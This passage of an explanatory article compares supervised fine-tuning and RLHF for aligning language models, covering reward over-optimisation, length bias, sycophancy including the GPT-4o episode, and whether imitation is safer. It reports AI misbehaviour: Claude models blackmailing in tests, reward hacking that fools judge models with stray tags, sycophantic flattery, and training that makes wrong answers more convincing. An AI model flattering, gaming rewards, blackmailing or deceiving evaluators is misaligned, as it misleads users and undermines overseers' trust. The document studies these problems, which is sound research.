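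Training on the advice also improved behaviour in a broader set of automated tests, whereas training on dilemmas like the original ones mostly fixed just the original problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anybody, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The researchers mostly used SFT in these experiments because it was quicker to experiment with, and they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The results therefore don't show that SFT is better than reinforcement learning at teaching values. The content of the training data made the difference. The best demonstrations also depended on a judgement of quality, because Claude had compared each answer with a written standard and improved it.

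Training on documents can improve a model's behaviour before it sees any demonstrations. Training on texts about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. Two models with identical fine-tuning ended up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on first.

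Claude also learned facts about its constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model trained on conversations may learn the information, but may also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. Gao and Schulman saw the same risk in demonstrations that contain facts new to the model.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on a learned reward, so it is closer to RLHF than most of the other studies. The goal was to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests without reasoning less well. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Higher scores on AttaQ and AIR-Bench mean safer responses, and the last column gives accuracy on competition mathematics.

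| Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |

Reinforcement learning did best, but the choice of demonstrations made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Training on STAR-1, which has only about a thousand examples, came close to reinforcement learning, while training on SafeChain did not improve safety. STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, so they suited this model unusually well. On an unrelated model from IBM, the same supervised fine-tuning improved the AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 on this model.

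AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, but neither safety test measures whether the model also refuses harmless ones. Some of the safety gains may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general.

Training on demonstrations unrelated to safety can also affect a model's safety. Ren and colleagues' model became more likely to answer harmful requests after it was trained on math solutions with long reasoning. It would produce reasoning that justified complying, for instance by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the reasoning.

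### How current recipes combine the two

Jiang and colleagues surveyed work from 2023 to 2025 and found that researchers increasingly used SFT and reinforcement learning together. According to Yu and colleagues, many followed DeepSeek-R1 in using SFT before reinforcement learning, while others skipped SFT. Their own results suggest that starting with SFT matters most for weaker models. SFT before GRPO added 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points for the three weaker models, but only 1.0 for the strongest. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, the strongest model gained nothing from SFT.

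Starting with SFT also makes reinforcement learning more stable. Chu and colleagues found that their model needed SFT first to make its output format consistent, even though further SFT hurt its performance under new rules. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's reward kept rising after accuracy on new problems had begun to fall, and starting with SFT made this less severe.

To align a model, Anthropic trains it on documents about its constitution, then on demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and then by reinforcement learning in a varied set of situations. To test whether the effects of the early training last, the researchers prepared several versions of a small Claude model and gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. Variety in the reinforcement learning also helped. When the researchers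 added descriptions of tools to ordinary harmful requests, the model improved faster on ethical dilemmas, although it never needed the tools.

Other recipes mix the two methods instead of running one after the other. Jiang and colleagues describe one that switches to SFT for the hardest questions and another that switches when the model's own attempts are going badly. A third gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest, training it on the beginning by imitation and on the rest by reward. All three bring in demonstrations when the model's own samples contain too few good answers to reinforce.

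## What misalignment does a learned reward introduce?

Maximum likelihood trains a model to resemble human text, which is only a proxy for being useful. RLHF replaces this proxy with another, the approval that a reward model predicts. The reward model may mispredict which answer labellers would choose, and labellers may choose the worse answer. More comparisons from the same labellers reduce the first kind of error, but they train the reward model to reproduce the second kind more accurately.

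### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise their summariser before the reward model stopped being a useful guide. They trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that labellers liked less. One of these models reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model, compared with only 3.2 nats for best-of-64 sampling. Optimising ROUGE had a similar effect, except that quality peaked sooner and at a lower level, so over-optimisation isn't limited to learned rewards.

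Measuring the effect precisely would take more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels, and the researchers optimised language models against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

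$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The score is zero for the starting model. The fitted constant $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

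Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so developers could optimise harder against them. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started out better. Its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Part of the shortfall comes from selecting on a noisy score. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of the quality. Choosing answers with high scores then also favours answers whose noise happens to be high, so on average only three quarters of the apparent improvement is real. But quality would still rise with the score, however hard one optimised. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to answers unlike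 any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold.

The gold model was a neural network of the same family as the reward models trained on its labels, so its mistakes may be more like theirs than human mistakes would be. Still, the same general pattern has appeared elsewhere. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4.

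Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true quality of the starting model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$,

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

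where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the average. Beyond that point, moving further from the starting model cannot help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good.

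Extra data therefore helps slowly, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and the researchers recorded the peak quality reached with each reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by just 40%, and peak quality followed that curve closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model, against 0.803 for growth with $\sqrt{M}$). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, which isn't true of real reward models, and the researchers selected among samples instead of training a language model. The formula also gives only an upper bound and doesn't describe how fast quality falls past the peak.

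### How much do the KL penalty and fresh comparisons help?

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimising a learned reward, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. In their experiments, a model's gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

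Newer results are more favourable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward. The first column below shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to general instructions beat reference answers. The other two columns show a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics.

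| Training | Instructions, reward model | Mathematics, language model as judge | Mathematics, checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped a lot when the reward came from a judge model and not at all when a program checked the answers, which fits the explanation that the penalty protects against errors in the reward. The researchers stopped all the runs in the first column early, so the penalty helped there beyond what early stopping alone achieved. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose steeply while accuracy collapsed. In a similar run with a smaller model, the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly.

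Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with one proportional to the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training away from steep peaks in the reward. If a tiny change to an answer causes a large change in its score, the score is probably wrong, because people's judgements rarely change that sharply. The method lets a model move far from its starting point as long as the reward there is smooth. Ackermann and colleagues accept that it could also favour a region where the reward is smooth but wrong. A reward that generally favours long or flattering answers might well have this problem.

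Other researchers keep a penalty but change its form. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual token-level penalty restricts useful learning as well as exploitation of the reward. In an adversarial test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), true quality rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It typically rose and then levelled off under a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes very large increases in an answer's probability.

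The other main remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the total distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds would raise the final score by $b\,d \ln k$, if the constants stayed the same. Taken literally, four rounds would allow a peak four times as high, but they cautioned that the estimate must fail at some point.

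Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, adding simulated preferences on 1,000 instructions each round. After one round, quality collapsed once the model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. Further rounds prevented this collapse, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The best results came from pooling all the comparisons collected so far and restarting from the SFT model each round. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues had assumed, the model often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

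### Longer answers

Reward models also have particular biases, and the best documented is a preference for longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. A reward model can therefore nearly match people on average and still make a consistent mistake that a policy will learn to exploit during optimisation.

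The bias probably arises because length is a useful clue in the training data, where longer summaries cover more of the post and labellers tend to like them. Length stops being a useful clue once every answer is long. The 48-token limit in the summarisation study restricted the effect of this bias, but chatbots have no such limit, and Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

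Researchers correct for length when they compare finished models, and the same correction can be added to the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested this with DPO. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because the model can still exploit features other than length.

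### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means affirming a user's beliefs even when they are false. Unlike the bias towards length, it can come directly from the labellers' preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' analysis of comparisons collected by Anthropic. Labellers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against reward models sometimes made answers less truthful and more agreeable.

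In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias of this kind grows during training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 62% of the time, the agreeing answer's reward is 0.5 points higher. The optimal model then agrees 41% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A modest bias in the comparisons can thus become almost invariable behaviour when the KL penalty is weak. The size of the change also depends on the product of the two starting probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.7, so a small bias has little effect on a model that nearly always corrects the user at the start.

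A reward that scores corrections higher on average can still increase agreement. Suppose that corrections always score 0, while 95% of the agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers then score −0.8 on average. With a strong penalty, $\beta = 5$, agreement falls from 30% to 27%. But it rises to 37% at $\beta = 1$ and to 90% at $\beta = 0.5$, because stronger optimisation concentrates probability on the few highest-scoring answers. Replacing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling doesn't remove this weakness.

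Shapira and colleagues report that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They derive the smallest deduction for agreeing answers that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the first example, taking 0.5 points off each agreeing answer would hold agreement at 30%. However, it is hard to know when the user is wrong, and a deduction for all agreement would also penalise the model for confirming true beliefs.

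*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a comparison cannot separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. This is right if the same people keep judging in the same way, since more of their choices would only give a more precise estimate of their bias. The argument is less convincing for comparisons in general, because a labeller who knows the user is wrong can choose the correction. Pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they agree with the user would then train the reward model not to reward agreement itself.

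The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

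The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So one learned reward had restrained the behaviour until another weakened its influence. The ratings came from the users the model was flattering, who were badly placed to notice the fault. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The developer Simon Willison quotes its early assessment that changes which looked beneficial separately may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

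According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials had responded well. Those trials measured the same kind of short-term approval as the new reward, so they were unlikely to show that the reward was misleading.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In an early experiment on learning from human judgements, a simulated robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and the people judging it took this for success. A reward model that perfectly predicted their judgements would have made the same mistake. Gao and colleagues say this gap between labels and real intent is the main thing their experiments leave out.

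There are many more ways for a wrong written answer to look right. Suppose a reference model's answers are 50% correct, 40% obviously wrong and 10% convincingly wrong, meaning that labellers don't notice the error. Labellers give correct and convincingly wrong answers a score of 1, and obviously wrong answers a score of −2. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal model is correct 81% of the time, obviously wrong 3% and convincingly wrong 16%. Errors fall from 50% of answers to 19%, but labellers would miss 83% of the remaining errors, compared with 20% before.

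Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive them, because training removes the errors they catch and reinforces those they miss. Similarly, crowdworkers who miss errors in assertive texts will reward assertiveness.

A KL penalty limits how far the model moves but does not otherwise address this, and fresh comparisons from the same labellers do not address it either. The labellers need to know more, or to have more time and better tools. The clearest evidence that this can work is Chen, Asai and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which false claims became much rarer when the judge checked answers against web pages. But in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, stray brackets and tags fooled the judge even though it was given the correct answer to every problem. Both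 experiments used machines as judges, so they are only indirect evidence of what human raters would gain from similar help.

### Fewer kinds of answer

RLHF can also make a model's answers less varied. Suppose the reference model can give ten good answers to a prompt and ten flawed ones, all equally likely. The reward model scores nine of the good answers at 0 and the flawed ones at −0.5. It mistakenly scores the tenth good answer at 0.3, although people like it no better than the other nine.

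| Model | The favoured answer | Nine other good answers | Ten flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 8% | 55% | 37% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 69% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$, temperature 3 | 20% | 66% | 14% |

With a weak penalty, an accidental difference in score decides most of the output. A stronger penalty preserves the variety but also keeps many of the flaws. Raising the temperature afterwards has the same drawback, because it flattens the differences that matter along with those that don't. (The last row applies the temperature to whole answers.)

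The loss of variety matters most in fiction or brainstorming, but it can also interfere with training, because reinforcement learning can't favor better answers over worse ones when they are all nearly identical. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same model from round to round, quality stopped improving as its output became less varied. Restarting from the SFT model avoided the problem but discarded any useful progress the model had made.

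### Is imitation safer?

Some AI safety researchers see these faults as signs of a more serious danger. They think a model that predicts human text stays close to what people write, so developers know roughly how it will behave, but that RLHF then changes this behaviour using a comparatively tiny number of biased judgements. Making a model more polite, for example, might unintentionally change other traits, because politeness is correlated with many of them in human writing.

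If a text predictor slanted its output towards some goal of its own, its predictions would become less accurate, and maximum likelihood training would penalize the slant. Training on human approval doesn't penalize a slant that pleases the raters. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the complaint that RLHF rewards whatever makes people press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. Critics also worry that RLHF removes the visible symptoms of a problem and gives developers a false sense of security.

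Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, defends RLHF as a basic step researchers had to take before they could study harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, use the same ingredients. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a capable model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He answers the objection that RLHF hides problems by noting that researchers can still train models without it, or train one with weak raters and check the results with stronger ones.

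Christiano thinks RLHF is probably no more dangerous than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful, though he calls the question complicated and wants experiments to settle it. He accepts that a model trained on approval may seek high ratings by harmful means. But he says most of the behavioural changes that critics blame on RLHF also appear after supervised fine-tuning, and he sees no important safety property that is lost when a model is trained to predict demonstrators instead of web text. In either case, knowing what a model was trained to do doesn't tell developers what it is pursuing internally. Prompting a pure predictor to continue a text by a very capable future AI could also create much the same risks.

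Critics argue that imitation keeps a model near human behaviour, and they are right that optimising a reward can make very rare behaviour common. How far it does so depends on the method and the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it five points above everything else. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives that answer about once in 7,000 times. At $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 2% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.25$ almost always. Best-of-64 can raise the rate to at most 64 in a million, whatever the score.

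Staying near the training text is reassuring only if that text is safe to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues traced models' blackmail in Anthropic's tests to pretraining, which is imitation of human writing. Most demonstrations are now written by other models, many of which were trained with RLHF. A model that imitates these demonstrations can pick up the other models' flattery and persuasive mistakes without training on a reward.
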